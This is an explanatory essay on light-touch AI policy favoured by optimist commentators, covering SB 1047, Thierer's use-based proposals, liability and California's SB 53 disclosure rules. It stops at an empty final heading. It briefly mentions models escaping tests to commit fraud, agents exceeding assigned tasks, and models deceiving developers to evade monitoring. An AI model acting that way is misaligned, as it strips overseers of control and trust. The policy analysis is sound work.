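# Light-touch AI safety measures endorsed by optimist policy commentators

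## Who the optimists are and what they object to

Light-touch AI safety measures are rules that make AI companies disclose information, reward them for taking care, or punish them after harm occurs, without requiring government permission to train or release a model. The main alternative, licensing, requires companies to get that permission. Light-touch measures include a duty to publish safety plans, legal protection for employees who report dangers, certification by private auditors, penalties for harmful uses of AI, and defences against particular threats such as engineered viruses. Most concern frontier developers, the few companies that build the most capable general models, and catastrophic risk, roughly the risk of mass casualties or of damage on the order of a billion dollars.

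Some supporters of these measures are policy writers who doubt that an AI catastrophe is likely, or that government can regulate the technology well. They do not belong to a single school of thought, and they disagree about which measures to accept.

### The writers

Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, called himself "a regulation sceptic and techno-optimist" in a September 2025 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours. He began writing on AI at the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University. In 2025 he spent five months at the White House, where, according to his *Biography*, he was the main staff drafter of America's AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's AI strategy. He has also held posts at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, and at Fathom, an organisation that promotes private auditing of AI companies. In June 2026 he announced,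 in Hyperdimensional's *That Untravell'd World*, that he would join OpenAI on July 6 as Head of Strategic Futures and remain a nonresident fellow at the Foundation. He wrote that nobody at OpenAI would approve his writing in advance, but that lawsuits and confidential plans might keep him from discussing some subjects. He made his best-known proposal, for private certifiers, in April 2025, before this job. Since the announcement, he has written as someone whose employer would be bound by these rules.

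Adam Thierer is a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. In his written statement to a House subcommittee, *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”* (2025), he asks Congress for a single national framework instead of a patchwork of state laws.

Timothy B. Lee is a reporter who runs the reader-funded newsletter Understanding AI and hosts a podcast with Ball. *About Timothy B. Lee* lists the Washington Post, Vox and Ars Technica as his former employers. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are computer scientists who wrote the book *AI Snake Oil* and the essay "AI as Normal Technology". According to his *Bio*, Kapoor also helped found STABL, a research non-profit that works on society's resilience to advanced AI. The economist Tyler Cowen, of the Mercatus Center, and several writers at the libertarian Cato Institute take part in the same broad discussion.

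"Optimist" is a loose label for this group. *AI Snake Oil* is hardly a techno-optimist book, and even Ball, who accepts the word, told 80,000 Hours that there were "two wolves" in him. He expects much higher economic output by 2040 and puts the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at 80% or more, but he can also picture a future in which machines do nearly all the cognitive work while a few rich people collect rents. He has little patience with the view that the law need only punish the criminal who misuses a model, and said sarcastically that he would "look forward to suing" a terrorist who started a pandemic.

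### Prior approval and a central regulator

Thierer objects that prior approval reverses the burden of proof. He calls the American approach "try-first" and the European one "regulate-first", which he says treats developers as guilty of some theoretical future crime until they prove otherwise. The paperwork also falls hardest on small firms, which cannot afford large compliance departments.

Ball's objection has more to do with uncertainty about how AI will develop. He told 80,000 Hours that early rules create path dependency because industry and government build around them. He gave the example of open-source AI, which might turn out to be the best protection against a few companies holding too much power, or might turn out to be a terrible idea. A law written now could settle the matter the wrong way. He also cited continual learning, the ability of a model to pick up new skills while in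 use. If that comes from giving the model a much longer working memory, governance wouldn't need to change much, but a model that rewrites its own parameters every day would need quite different rules.

Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, objected that if lawmakers wait until they can see a danger clearly, they may have no time left to build the institutions to handle it, and that a rule passed early at least gives everyone practice. Ball answered that democratic government is reactive by design, and that acting early makes sense where the threat is well defined. Quantum computers will break today's encryption, for instance, so governments are already adopting new encryption standards. He put parts of biosecurity and cybersecurity in the same class, which partly explains why he supports regulating the sale of synthetic DNA while opposing most AI regulation. His answer does less to address Wiblin's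 concern about vaguer dangers, which may become clear only when they arrive.

Ball also has a more practical objection to approval. In June 2026, in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, he argued that recent federal restrictions on new models amounted to a licensing regime with no published standard. An official with no agreed test of safety will refuse every request to release a model. Developers recover much of the cost of training in the few months after release, so each week of delay is expensive.

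Ball (2025) argues against a central regulator in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. He draws on public choice economics, which studies regulators as people with their own incentives. He worries at least as much about other interest groups influencing the agency as about the regulated companies capturing it. AI threatens the income of lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies, and a single agency would give all of them one place to lobby, perhaps for a rule that a licensed human must review AI output. He also doubts that Congress would fund the agency. The bureau that enforces export controls on AI chips has support from both parties, yet it is underfunded and uses antiquated computer systems.

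Thierer only partly shares this objection. He would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation oversee the safety of frontier models, with more authority and funding if Congress chooses. He wants to stop the fifty states from overseeing it themselves.

### SB 1047

These arguments peaked over the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and more than $100 million to train. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft, build in the ability to shut it down, and write a safety protocol with tests for "critical harm". The developer could not have released the model, or used it for much beyond testing, if it posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. The bill also called for yearly independent audits from 2026, safety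 incident reports to the state's Attorney General, whistleblower protections, and a new Board of Frontier Models to approve changes to the rules on which models were covered.

Supporters called SB 1047 light-touch, and in one sense it was, since no official had to approve a release. But the state could have sued over a release before anyone was hurt. On a Lawfare podcast with Ball, Alan Rozenshtein asked whether the core of the bill was fairly described as a kind of negligence law that the government could enforce even without a specific harm. On that reading, the bill falls just outside the light-touch category.

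Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he objected that the bill selected models by size and cost, although a small specialised model might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. He was not an optimist in the sense used here, since he also wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting and that safety protocols "must be adopted".

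Ball welcomed the veto the next day in Hyperdimensional's *What Comes After SB 1047?* because he thought the bill tried to do too much at once. But he was alarmed by Newsom's reasoning that the danger lies in where AI is used. Ball foresaw that this would lead to rules for each setting, with disclosure forms and impact assessments for every business that tried something new with a computer. He suggested splitting the bill into smaller pieces and asked whether audits, whistleblower protection or transparency might each find a consensus.

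That has more or less happened. Newsom commissioned a report from a group of experts, and Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* noted that its recommendations mostly mirrored the policies he had just vetoed but notably left out legal liability. California passed a disclosure law, SB 53, in 2025. Newsom signed two bills on AI auditors in September 2026, as reported in Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

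Ball supported SB 53. He told 80,000 Hours that he had changed his mind partly because OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, within about a month of SB 1047's final amendments, and serious capabilities suddenly looked close. He would rather regulate companies than models, and he still disliked the computing threshold that SB 53 kept, because the computing power needed for a given capability falls sharply within a year.

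### Liability, and the two ways a model can do harm

Liability was the part left out, and these writers disagree with many safety advocates about it. A tort is a wrongful act that injures someone or damages property and for which the victim can sue, such as running a red light and hitting a cyclist. Under negligence, the most common form, the defendant pays only if they failed to take reasonable care.

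A lawsuit over AI harm may have several possible defendants. The developer is the company that trains the model, and the deployer is whoever puts it to work, such as a bank that uses it to sort loan applications. How the harm came about also matters. Misuse is harm that a person does with a model's help, as when a fraudster has it write convincing emails to pensioners. Loss of control is harm that a model does against the intentions of its developer or user. Ball's example in the *Framework* is an OpenAI model that escapes from a test and starts to defraud strangers on the internet.

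Ball thinks OpenAI should probably be open to a lawsuit in the escape case, but he would protect developers from lawsuits over misuse if they meet certain conditions. His argument starts from the legal test of whether the defendant could reasonably have foreseen the harm. A railway company can foresee most of the ways people might misuse a railway. But people use intelligence in everything they do, so almost any crime committed with a model's help is foreseeable in some sense, and the developer would be liable for all of them. Providers of other basic technologies do not have that liability. Victims of telephone fraud cannot sue the phone company, and a power company is liable when its badly maintained line starts a fire but not when a customer uses the electricity to commit a crime.

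He adds that lawsuits work poorly anyway. Only about half of the compensation in American tort cases reaches the victims, compared with an estimated 85% in the federal scheme for vaccine injuries. Most cases end in dismissal or settlement and so set no precedent. By the 1980s the expansion of tort law had left vaccine makers and day-care centres struggling to buy insurance.

The phone-company comparison is weaker than it looks because, as Ball himself says, many of the industries with this protection are among the most heavily regulated in the country. The public gave up the right to sue and got regulation in return. If AI developers had the same protection but no regulator, the public would get nothing in return. Ball recognizes this problem and does not think policing users can solve it. If criminals used AI agents to commit 10,000 frauds in a day, the police would have to chase each case,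 while the developer would have little or no duty to prevent the next 10,000. He therefore proposes giving developers the protection only in exchange for private certification.

Loss of control fits this framework badly, because a lawsuit comes after the damage, and an escaped model may do a great deal of damage. SB 1047 covered this case by including in its definition of critical harm a model that acts with little human oversight and does something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. From the New World's *Need to Know* quotes Lee's view that one of the bill's official sponsors, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, was mainly worried about AI disempowering or killing humanity.

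In September 2025 Ball put the odds of a model going rogue "quite low". He argued that the most successful conquerors of modern times are businesses, so a machine that wanted power would do better to create wealth than to start a war. By August 2026 he was giving the danger more weight. In *Introducing Intelligence Age*, a post on his team's new OpenAI blog, Ball (2026) wrote that "we must also be open to risks that do not originate with malicious humans". He pointed to an incident that year involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, in which AI agents went beyond their assigned tasks.

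### What they accept

Ball and Thierer both dislike SB 1047, but the policies they have said they want from Congress overlap less than that would suggest.

| Measure | Ball | Thierer, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure by developers | For: make the state disclosure laws federal. Hyperdimensional, June 2026 | Open to federal transparency rules; against state laws on frontier models |
| Whistleblower protection | Raised as a question, without an answer. Hyperdimensional, September 2024 | Not addressed |
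| Private certification | For: government licenses the private auditors. Ball, April 2025, and Hyperdimensional, June 2026 | Not addressed, though he would block state rules that require audits for bias |
| Use-based rules | For enforcing existing law after harm; thinks this insufficient and fears paperwork beforehand. Ball, April 2025 | For: states police harmful uses under general laws, after the fact |
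| Threat-specific defences | For: DNA synthesis screening, disease surveillance, software patching. Hyperdimensional, June 2026 | Not addressed |

The sharpest disagreement is over state regulation. Ball backed California's disclosure law and wants Congress to copy it. Thierer wants Congress to override state regulation of frontier labs and models. He says new federal rules "could include" transparency requirements or tailored liability, but he doesn't call for either. If Congress overrode the state rules without adding federal ones, developers would have fewer duties than they have now.

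### Four questions for any regime

The vetoed bill is a useful benchmark for these measures because it included some answer to each of four questions that a safety regime must address.

1. Does anyone learn of the danger? Under SB 1047 developers had to report safety incidents to the Attorney General, including cases where a model's own unprompted behaviour raised the risk of critical harm.
2. Must anyone act on it? A developer could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk.
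3. Can anyone stop a model? The developer had to be able to shut down training and every copy under its control. A stolen copy would have kept running.
4. Do the parts work together? An employee could take a warning to the Attorney General, who could demand the full safety protocol and the auditor's report and then sue.

The fourth question is the difficult one for Ball's idea of passing the pieces separately, because an employee may gain the right to report a danger that no rule requires the company to fix.

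## Rules for uses, not models: Adam Thierer's proposal to Congress

A use-based rule applies to what someone does with an AI system, such as cheating a customer or rejecting a job applicant because of her race. A development rule applies to building the system, for example by requiring tests before release. In his September 2025 testimony, Thierer proposed this distinction as a general way to divide AI regulation between the federal government and the states. The states would police uses after the fact, and any rules on development would be federal, with a few possible exceptions.

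### What he asked Congress to enact

Thierer wants Congress to override state rules on frontier models and state requirements for bias audits. He also wants it to have the National Institute of Standards and Technology run a standing working group on the issues Congress leaves to the states. The group would, for example, write common definitions for the states' many child safety bills. If the country wants advance checks for biased algorithms at all, he would make them federal and base them on existing civil rights law.

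Thierer opposes state rules on frontier models partly because state officials lack the technical expertise and classified intelligence that federal officials can draw on. He also argues that one or two large states end up setting the rules for everyone, because companies that operate nationally have to meet the strictest standard. More than 1,000 AI bills were pending across the country when he testified, over 130 of them in New York.

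Thierer points out that Congress has overridden state law before, in aviation, railroads, and food and drugs. These precedents support his proposal less than he suggests. The medical-device statute he quotes stops states from adding to federal requirements that are themselves heavy. The maker of a pacemaker, for example, needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration before selling it. With frontier models, Congress would be removing state rules before it had written many of its own.

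Thierer expects much existing law to apply to AI. In April 2025 comments to a House working group, *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, Thierer (2025) listed laws against unfair and deceptive business practices, civil rights laws, the power to recall dangerous products, and ordinary lawsuits. His testimony quotes the Massachusetts Attorney General's office, which announced in 2024 that the state's consumer protection, anti-discrimination and data security laws apply to AI as they would to anything else. Under his proposal, states would also keep control over AI in their own police forces, schools and elections.

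### The learning period

Deciding which state laws to override is difficult, and in April 2025 Thierer wasn't sure Congress could agree on it. His fallback was a "learning period moratorium", a temporary ban on certain new AI rules. It would bind federal agencies as well as states and cities, while older laws would still apply to AI. At a minimum, it would stop states from regulating the power or capabilities of frontier models.

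Thierer claimed the pause would have two benefits. It would give small companies and open-source developers, whom early regulation might ruin, room to grow. It would also give policymakers time to find out which problems are real and to test their predictions before writing rules.

Thierer gave two examples of earlier pauses, and neither ended soon after the learning was done. The Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 stopped states from imposing special taxes on internet access, and Congress made it permanent in 2016. A 2004 law held back federal safety rules for commercial human spaceflight, and that pause is due to expire in 2028. In his comments, Thierer did not set a length for the AI pause or specify what evidence would end it early.

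Within weeks, Congress considered such a ban in a provision of that summer's budget bill, which would have stopped states from enforcing AI laws. *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* (Frazier and Thierer, 2025) explained the provision, which failed. A narrower version appeared in June 2026 in a discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. The draft would bar states from regulating the development of AI models for three years, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). The draft also contained federal measures against catastrophic risk.

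### The White House framework of March 2026

By then the Trump administration had adopted much of Thierer's programme. On March 20, the White House released its *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a set of recommendations to Congress. *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, traces the document to an executive order of December 2025. That order had already pressured states not to enforce onerous AI laws by making broadband funding conditional on compliance, according to Reason's *Trump Just Released a Framework to Govern AI* (2026).

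The framework would bar states from regulating AI development. It would also stop them from unduly burdening the use of AI for anything that is lawful without it, and from penalizing developers when third parties use their models to break the law. States would keep their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and child safety, and could enforce them against developers as well as users. Congress would not create a new agency to regulate AI. Existing regulators would handle AI in their own sectors, with industry-led standards.

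The framework contains little on catastrophic risk. The White House wants national security agencies to have enough technical skill to understand frontier models, and to plan for dangers in consultation with the developers. It does not ask Congress to require any developer to publish a safety plan or report an incident.

Reason reported that Thierer welcomed the framework as evidence of the president's "try-first" approach. In *White House AI Legislative Vision Stresses Need for a Pro-Innovation National Framework*, his institute, R Street, praised the refusal to create a new regulator. It contrasted the framework with a 291-page bill from Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, whose liability provisions it expected to lead to many lawsuits. R Street expected Congress to override state rules mainly for large frontier labs and models, and to leave many other state policies alone. It was concerned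 that some of the recommendations on online safety, copyright and speech might conflict with the First Amendment.

Others asked what the public would get in exchange. The Foundation for American Innovation, in *The White House AI Framework Represents Real Progress* (2026), described a consensus that Congress should not override state laws without also passing a national framework, and thought the White House had begun to fill one in. Bloomberg's Dave Lee, in *The White House’s AI Plan Is Anything But* (2026), called the plan a blueprint for AI companies to carry on as usual, with only the states in their way. Lee's description is nearly right for frontier safety, since the framework would remove the state rules and not replace them with any duty on developers.

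### After Mythos

Within weeks, Anthropic's Mythos model had made the administration less relaxed. Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026 but considered it too dangerous for general release because of its hacking ability. *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) recounts that companies with early access warned that it could undermine the security of critical infrastructure, and that officials began to show interest in clamping down. Ball's think tank, the Foundation for American Innovation, published *No to Laissez-Faire on AI, Yes to a Light Touch* (2026), a commentary whose title marked some distance from Thierer's side of the camp.

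The federal response was improvised, and free-market writers disliked it. The American Enterprise Institute's *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance* argued that companies were only nominally free to release models, because in practice they had to satisfy standards "devised in secret". "We're now in the worst of all worlds," Thierer said in August, in remarks reprinted as the R Street Institute's *Washington's strategy to fight the threat of Chinese AI* (2026). He cited arbitrary federal decisions, no statute to guide them, and 1,800 state bills, many concerning frontier models.

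Thierer wanted Congress to act, but there were concessions he would not accept. When press reports suggested that the White House might trade federal preemption (the overriding of state law) for tech companies' support of several online safety bills, he and Josh Withrow urged the companies to refuse, in the R Street Institute's *AI Preemption in Exchange for Unconstitutional Online Safety Bills* (2026). The summer's incidents with AI agents did not persuade him to support controls on development either. In September, he and Nicholas Thielman published R Street's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026), which attacked a bill that would pause advanced AI development indefinitely, create a cabinet department to control the technology, and punish some violations with up to 20 years in prison.

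### From harm to penalty

Suppose a man uses a chatbot to write emails that seem to come from a pensioner's bank, and she sends him $5,000. If she complains to the police or her state's attorney general, and investigators trace the emails and money to him, a prosecutor can charge him under a fraud statute that may be older than computers. The prosecutor has to prove that he deceived her to get the money, but nothing about the chatbot. If he is convicted, the court can jail him and order him to repay her.

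The defendant may also be a company. If a bank's software rejects loan applicants because of their race, the enforcer takes action against the bank under civil rights law, and the bank can't avoid liability by blaming the software. The company that trained the model usually isn't a defendant in either case, unless it did something wrong itself, such as lying to customers about what the model could do.

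Texas has added some prohibitions written specifically for AI. Governor Greg Abbott signed the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act in June 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. Under the act, nobody may develop or deploy an AI system in order to:

- incite people to suicide, violence or crime
- discriminate unlawfully against a protected group
- violate people's constitutional rights
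- produce child sexual abuse material or unlawful sexual deepfakes

The act also bars state and local agencies from using AI to give people social scores that lead to unjustified treatment, and it restricts their use of AI to identify people from biometric data without consent.

Most of the act depends on intent. If a hiring tool rejects far more women than men, that alone does not break the ban on discrimination, because the state has to show that someone meant to discriminate. For constitutional rights and sexual material, the forbidden purpose must be the developer's or deployer's sole intent. A company that sells a general-purpose model will almost never have such a sole intent, whatever its customers do. An intent test also leaves prosecutors little basis for a case when a model causes harm without a malicious user.

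Only the Texas Attorney General can enforce the act, and victims cannot sue under it. The Attorney General must give the company notice and 60 days to fix the problem. After that, a court can impose penalties of $10,000 to $12,000 for each violation the company could have fixed, $80,000 to $200,000 for each one it could not, and up to $40,000 a day if the violation continues. The act protects a company that finds the violation through its own testing, and it does not hold a company liable for another person's prohibited use of its system.

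### The case for policing uses

The best argument for this approach is that the same model has innocent and criminal uses. A model that can write a fake email from a bank can also write the bank's real warning about fake emails. Testing the model before release can show how well it writes, but not who will use it or why. In his 2025 comments, Thierer therefore advises federal agencies to regulate the outputs and outcomes of AI systems rather than their inputs.

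Existing laws, such as fraud statutes, also continue to apply when developers change how they train their models. A rule that covers only models above a certain size can miss the next important advance. Ball notes that several thresholds written before reasoning models appeared would not have covered them, although they were plainly at the frontier.

The best figures on the cost to small firms come from privacy law. *Guardrails, Not Roadblocks* (Marar, 2026), a Mercatus Center researcher's mostly favourable response to the White House framework, cites a 2022 study of the European Union's privacy regulation. After the regulation took effect, 33% fewer new apps entered the European market than the researchers expected. Marar also cites an estimate that complying with California's privacy act cost businesses $55 billion. That figure looks rough, since estimates of the number of affected businesses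 range from about 16,000 to 570,000.

These figures concern rules that apply to every business with a customer database, so they support Thierer's opposition to state laws that would require paperwork from any employer or lender using AI. They are much weaker evidence against rules for frontier developers. The vetoed California bill applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train, and no small startup spends that. Thierer's side can fairly answer, as Ball would, that a fixed computing threshold will cover smaller companies later, but a legislature can raise the threshold or define the covered companies differently.

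### Paperwork in advance

Ball supports enforcing existing law after harm occurs, but he worries that many laws called use-based regulation impose duties before any harm occurs. He cites Colorado's 2024 AI law and the European Union's AI Act, which requires some organisations to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they use a high-risk system. Businesses must do this in addition to following existing discrimination and consumer laws. Ball argues that the paperwork also doesn't establish what responsible use looks like. He would rather have regulators write measurable standards for the industries they know.

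Thierer agrees with nearly all of this. In his testimony, he cites the same Colorado law as a warning and notes that the state's governor, Jared Polis, asked Congress to override laws like it. So the argument is more a prediction of what legislators will do when told to regulate uses than an objection to Thierer's programme.

Ball's prediction has some support even in the White House framework. The framework calls for light regulation, yet it asks Congress to require age checks on AI services that minors are likely to use, along with features that reduce the risk of self-harm and sexual exploitation. These may be good rules, but companies would have to follow them before anyone was hurt. Thierer's remedy for state versions of such rules is federal preemption, which has no effect until Congress passes it.

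### Ten thousand frauds in a day

Even if legislators follow Thierer's programme exactly, it is still open to Ball's other objection, about 10,000 frauds committed in a day with AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own).

Under a purely use-based system, the police and consumer protection agencies investigate the frauds. If 10,000 victims were spread evenly across the states, each state would have 200, and each office would see only its own share. At ten hours per case, a single day's frauds would take 100,000 hours to investigate, or about a year's work for 50 investigators, and the criminals could repeat them the next day. Ordinary fraud law deters people partly because fraud takes effort, which limits how many victims a person can cheat before getting caught. AI agents remove much of that effort, while the police get no matching increase in staff.

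The victims pay first, though they may get some money back if the police catch the criminals in time. Taxpayers pay for the investigations, and Ball calls it "fundamentally unjust" if government has to carry the whole burden. The developer pays nothing and may even have earned subscription fees from the criminals. It may want to stop them to protect its reputation, but the law gives it little reason to spend money on doing so.

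Now suppose the law requires the developer to take reasonable steps against fraud. If the model runs on the developer's own servers, the company may see that the 10,000 cases come from a handful of accounts sending nearly identical instructions, a pattern no single police force could see. Ball includes monitoring for illicit requests among the safeguards for which only a developer can take primary responsibility. Closing those accounts could prevent the next day's frauds, and the company's records could help the police find the people behind them. The business that profits from the model would pay for prevention, and one improvement in detection would protect every potential victim.

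This works much less well for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Their developers usually can't monitor use, as Ball acknowledges, and a determined fraudster could switch to one. A duty on developers would therefore stop some frauds and push others to open-weight models, but it would still help, because every extra step takes the criminal time and money.

The Texas act would not create such a duty, because it does not hold developers liable for another person's prohibited use. The White House framework would stop any state from penalizing developers for such use. But the White House does ask Congress to strengthen law enforcement against AI impersonation scams that target the elderly. More investigators would help, but taxpayers would still pay to deal with the scams after they happen.

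### The best reply

Thierer's testimony does not discuss mass fraud, but his position allows a decent answer. Developers would still be subject to general law. If a company promised to screen out scammers and did not, the state could pursue it for deceiving its customers. Marar argues, in the context of copyright, that courts have repeatedly managed to apply old principles to new technology. Congress could wait for evidence before addressing the harder cases. If thousands of frauds do appear, investigators will learn how the criminals work and which developers ignored the signs. Congress can then write a narrow duty based on those findings, perhaps the tailored liability that Thierer has not ruled out. A broad duty written today might mostly burden small and open-source developers who cannot carry it out.

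That is a reasonable answer for fraud, where the harm comes in many small pieces and the country can learn from early cases, but a poor one for an engineered virus or an attack on the power grid, where the first case may be the catastrophe. It also relies on Congress to write the duty once there is evidence for it. After the November 2026 elections, Thierer himself wrote in R Street Institute's *What the Midterms Mean for Technology and AI* (2026) that the new Democratic majority was unlikely to pass a comprehensive AI law and would probably prefer investigations and subpoenas, leaving the states to keep adding rules. The Cato Institute's Londono (2026) was more hopeful in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*. Many new members want heavy regulation, but any bill has to survive a presidential veto, and Londono thinks that could push Congress towards a light-touch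 law.

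## California's SB 53: what frontier developers must disclose, and what disclosure has shown

Thierer would stop states from regulating frontier developers at all. California has regulated them since January 1, 2026, when the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), it was the first of the few state bills aimed at catastrophic AI risk to become law. Large developers must write, publish and follow their own safety rules, and report a narrow class of incidents to the state. No developer needs the state's permission to train or release a model.

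### Who has to comply

California's *SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting later fine-tuning. A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year is a "large frontier developer". Most of the duties and all of the fines apply only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer must report a critical safety incident but faces no civil penalty under the act for failing to.

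The act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do one of three things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
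- escape the control of its developer or user

The definition therefore includes loss of control as well as misuse. It excludes information that people could easily find elsewhere.

### Promises that become binding

A large developer must write, publish, implement and comply with a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what protections it then applies, and how it reviews those protections before releasing the model or using it extensively itself. It must also describe how the company uses outside assessors, secures unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), responds to incidents, and manages the risk that a model used internally will get around the company's oversight.

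The act sets no minimum standard for any of these arrangements. For example, a framework has to describe the company's approach to outside assessors, but the company doesn't have to hire any.

SB 53 has some force because it requires developers to "comply with" the frameworks they publish. For example, a company's framework might say that it will not release a model capable of helping an amateur make a dangerous virus until outside biologists have tested the safeguards. SB 53 does not require that promise, but if the company then releases the model without the tests, the Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million. The company can change the promise, as long as it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days.

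The maximum penalty of one million dollars is at most 0.2% of a large developer's yearly revenue, but it applies to each violation. A materially false statement about following the framework also counts as a violation, unless the company made it reasonably and in good faith.

### Reports on new models, and on models in the lab

When a frontier developer releases a new model, it must publish a transparency report. The report gives the developer's website, a way to contact the company, the model's release date, the languages and types of output it supports, its intended uses and any restrictions. A large developer must also include summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and the role of outside evaluators. It can remove trade secrets and material that would endanger security, but it must describe what it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full text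 for five years.

A developer does not need such a report for a model it uses only internally. Instead, large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

The act specifies almost nothing about what those summaries must contain. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that companies increasingly use very capable models internally to automate AI research, with little outside oversight and little guidance on what to disclose. They propose that companies describe what the model can do, how staff use it, what safeguards apply and who is in charge of it. The state could ask for those details without having any power to approve the model.

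### Which incidents count

A critical safety incident is any of the following:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, and this results in death or bodily injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

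The developer must report the incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The public cannot obtain these reports under California's public records law. The Office must send the Legislature and the Governor a yearly summary with the names removed, starting January 1, 2027, so there is no official count yet.

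The act also protects employees who report dangers.

### Why some optimists accepted it

Ball called SB 53 a "victory for reasonable voices" in TechCrunch's *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI’s dangers*, an interview with the state senator who wrote both SB 53 and SB 1047. In *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, the libertarian Reason Foundation called SB 53 "already a better first step" than SB 1047, which it described as heavy-handed. It liked that SB 53 relied on disclosure instead of technical requirements and approvals, because rules could then respond to "demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical harms".

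This support continued after the summer's incidents. In October 2026, John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute wrote in the institute's *Regulating the Frontier* that mandated transparency was "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

SB 53 left out SB 1047's audit and shutdown requirements and its ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk. Dropping the ban probably mattered most to people who distrust official judgement.

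The state compares a company's conduct with the company's own document. To win a case, the Attorney General needs evidence that the company broke a promise it published, but does not need to prove that the model was unsafe to release.

The act was also easy for the major developers to accept because, according to its own findings, they were already publishing frameworks voluntarily. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws up to June 2026, found that across the states, modest bills that mirrored industry practice passed while more demanding ones failed. SB 53 also leaves room for a national standard, since the Office of Emergency Services may let companies follow a federal incident-reporting rule instead of the state's if it is at least as strict.

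### The frameworks so far

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study at the Oxford Internet Institute, has the best record of the published frameworks. Zhu collected every public version he could find from the twelve developers that published frameworks after the 2024 international AI summit in Seoul. Six American developers have issued new texts since December 2025.

| Developer | New texts, December 2025 to July 2026 | Explanation of changes |
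|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0 (February 24) and four updates; separate Frontier Compliance Framework (December 19), revised three times | Long post for 3.0; marked-up copies for the four updates; changelog for the compliance framework |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 (April 17) | List of changes |
| Meta | Advanced AI Scaling Framework (April 7) | List of changes |
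| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework (February) | List of changes |
| OpenAI | Frontier Governance Framework (May 28), alongside its Preparedness Framework of April 2025 | New document |
| xAI | Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework (December 30), revised June 30 | None |

xAI's framework is the least informative about its own changes, but it is not unusually short on promises. By Zhu's count, the December text contained 48 commitments, compared with 39 in Google DeepMind's version 3.0 and about 60 in Anthropic's. The weakness lies in what xAI committed itself to. Its standard for releasing a system was a dishonesty rate of less than one in two on MASK, a test of whether models lie. In June, xAI replaced that number with a general statement that it applies acceptance criteria to each risk it identifies. Of the 34 material changes it made to existing commitments that month, 24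 weakened, moved or removed them.

Zhu found no explanation from xAI for this revision or any earlier one. SB 53 requires a published justification for a "material modification", a term it does not define. A rewrite on this scale would seem to qualify, though Zhu does not accuse xAI of breaking the law.

Companies with fuller frameworks have loosened theirs too. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework dropped a promise to pause training unilaterally if the company's safeguards fell behind, and Anthropic explained why at length. Meta changed its response to a high-risk model from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", and listed the change. Microsoft now discusses improvements to its framework at least every twelve months instead of every six, and attributed the change to "regulatory obligations". Both SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice call for a yearly review, so Microsoft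 may have lowered its voluntary standard to match the legal minimum.

Even companies that explain their revisions leave a lot out. Zhu examined 392 material changes in eight revisions with a published explanation. For 64% of the changes, a reader could not have learned from the explanation alone that the particular commitment had changed and in which direction. About half of those changes fell under a general heading that the company did mention, and the rest went unmentioned. The explanations left 70% of weakened commitments unidentified, compared with 52% of strengthened ones.

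These figures are tentative because AI models did much of the initial sorting and no second person independently checked Zhu's judgements. Some of the revisions predate SB 53, and there are too few on either side of January 2026 to show whether the law made any difference.

### The first alleged violation

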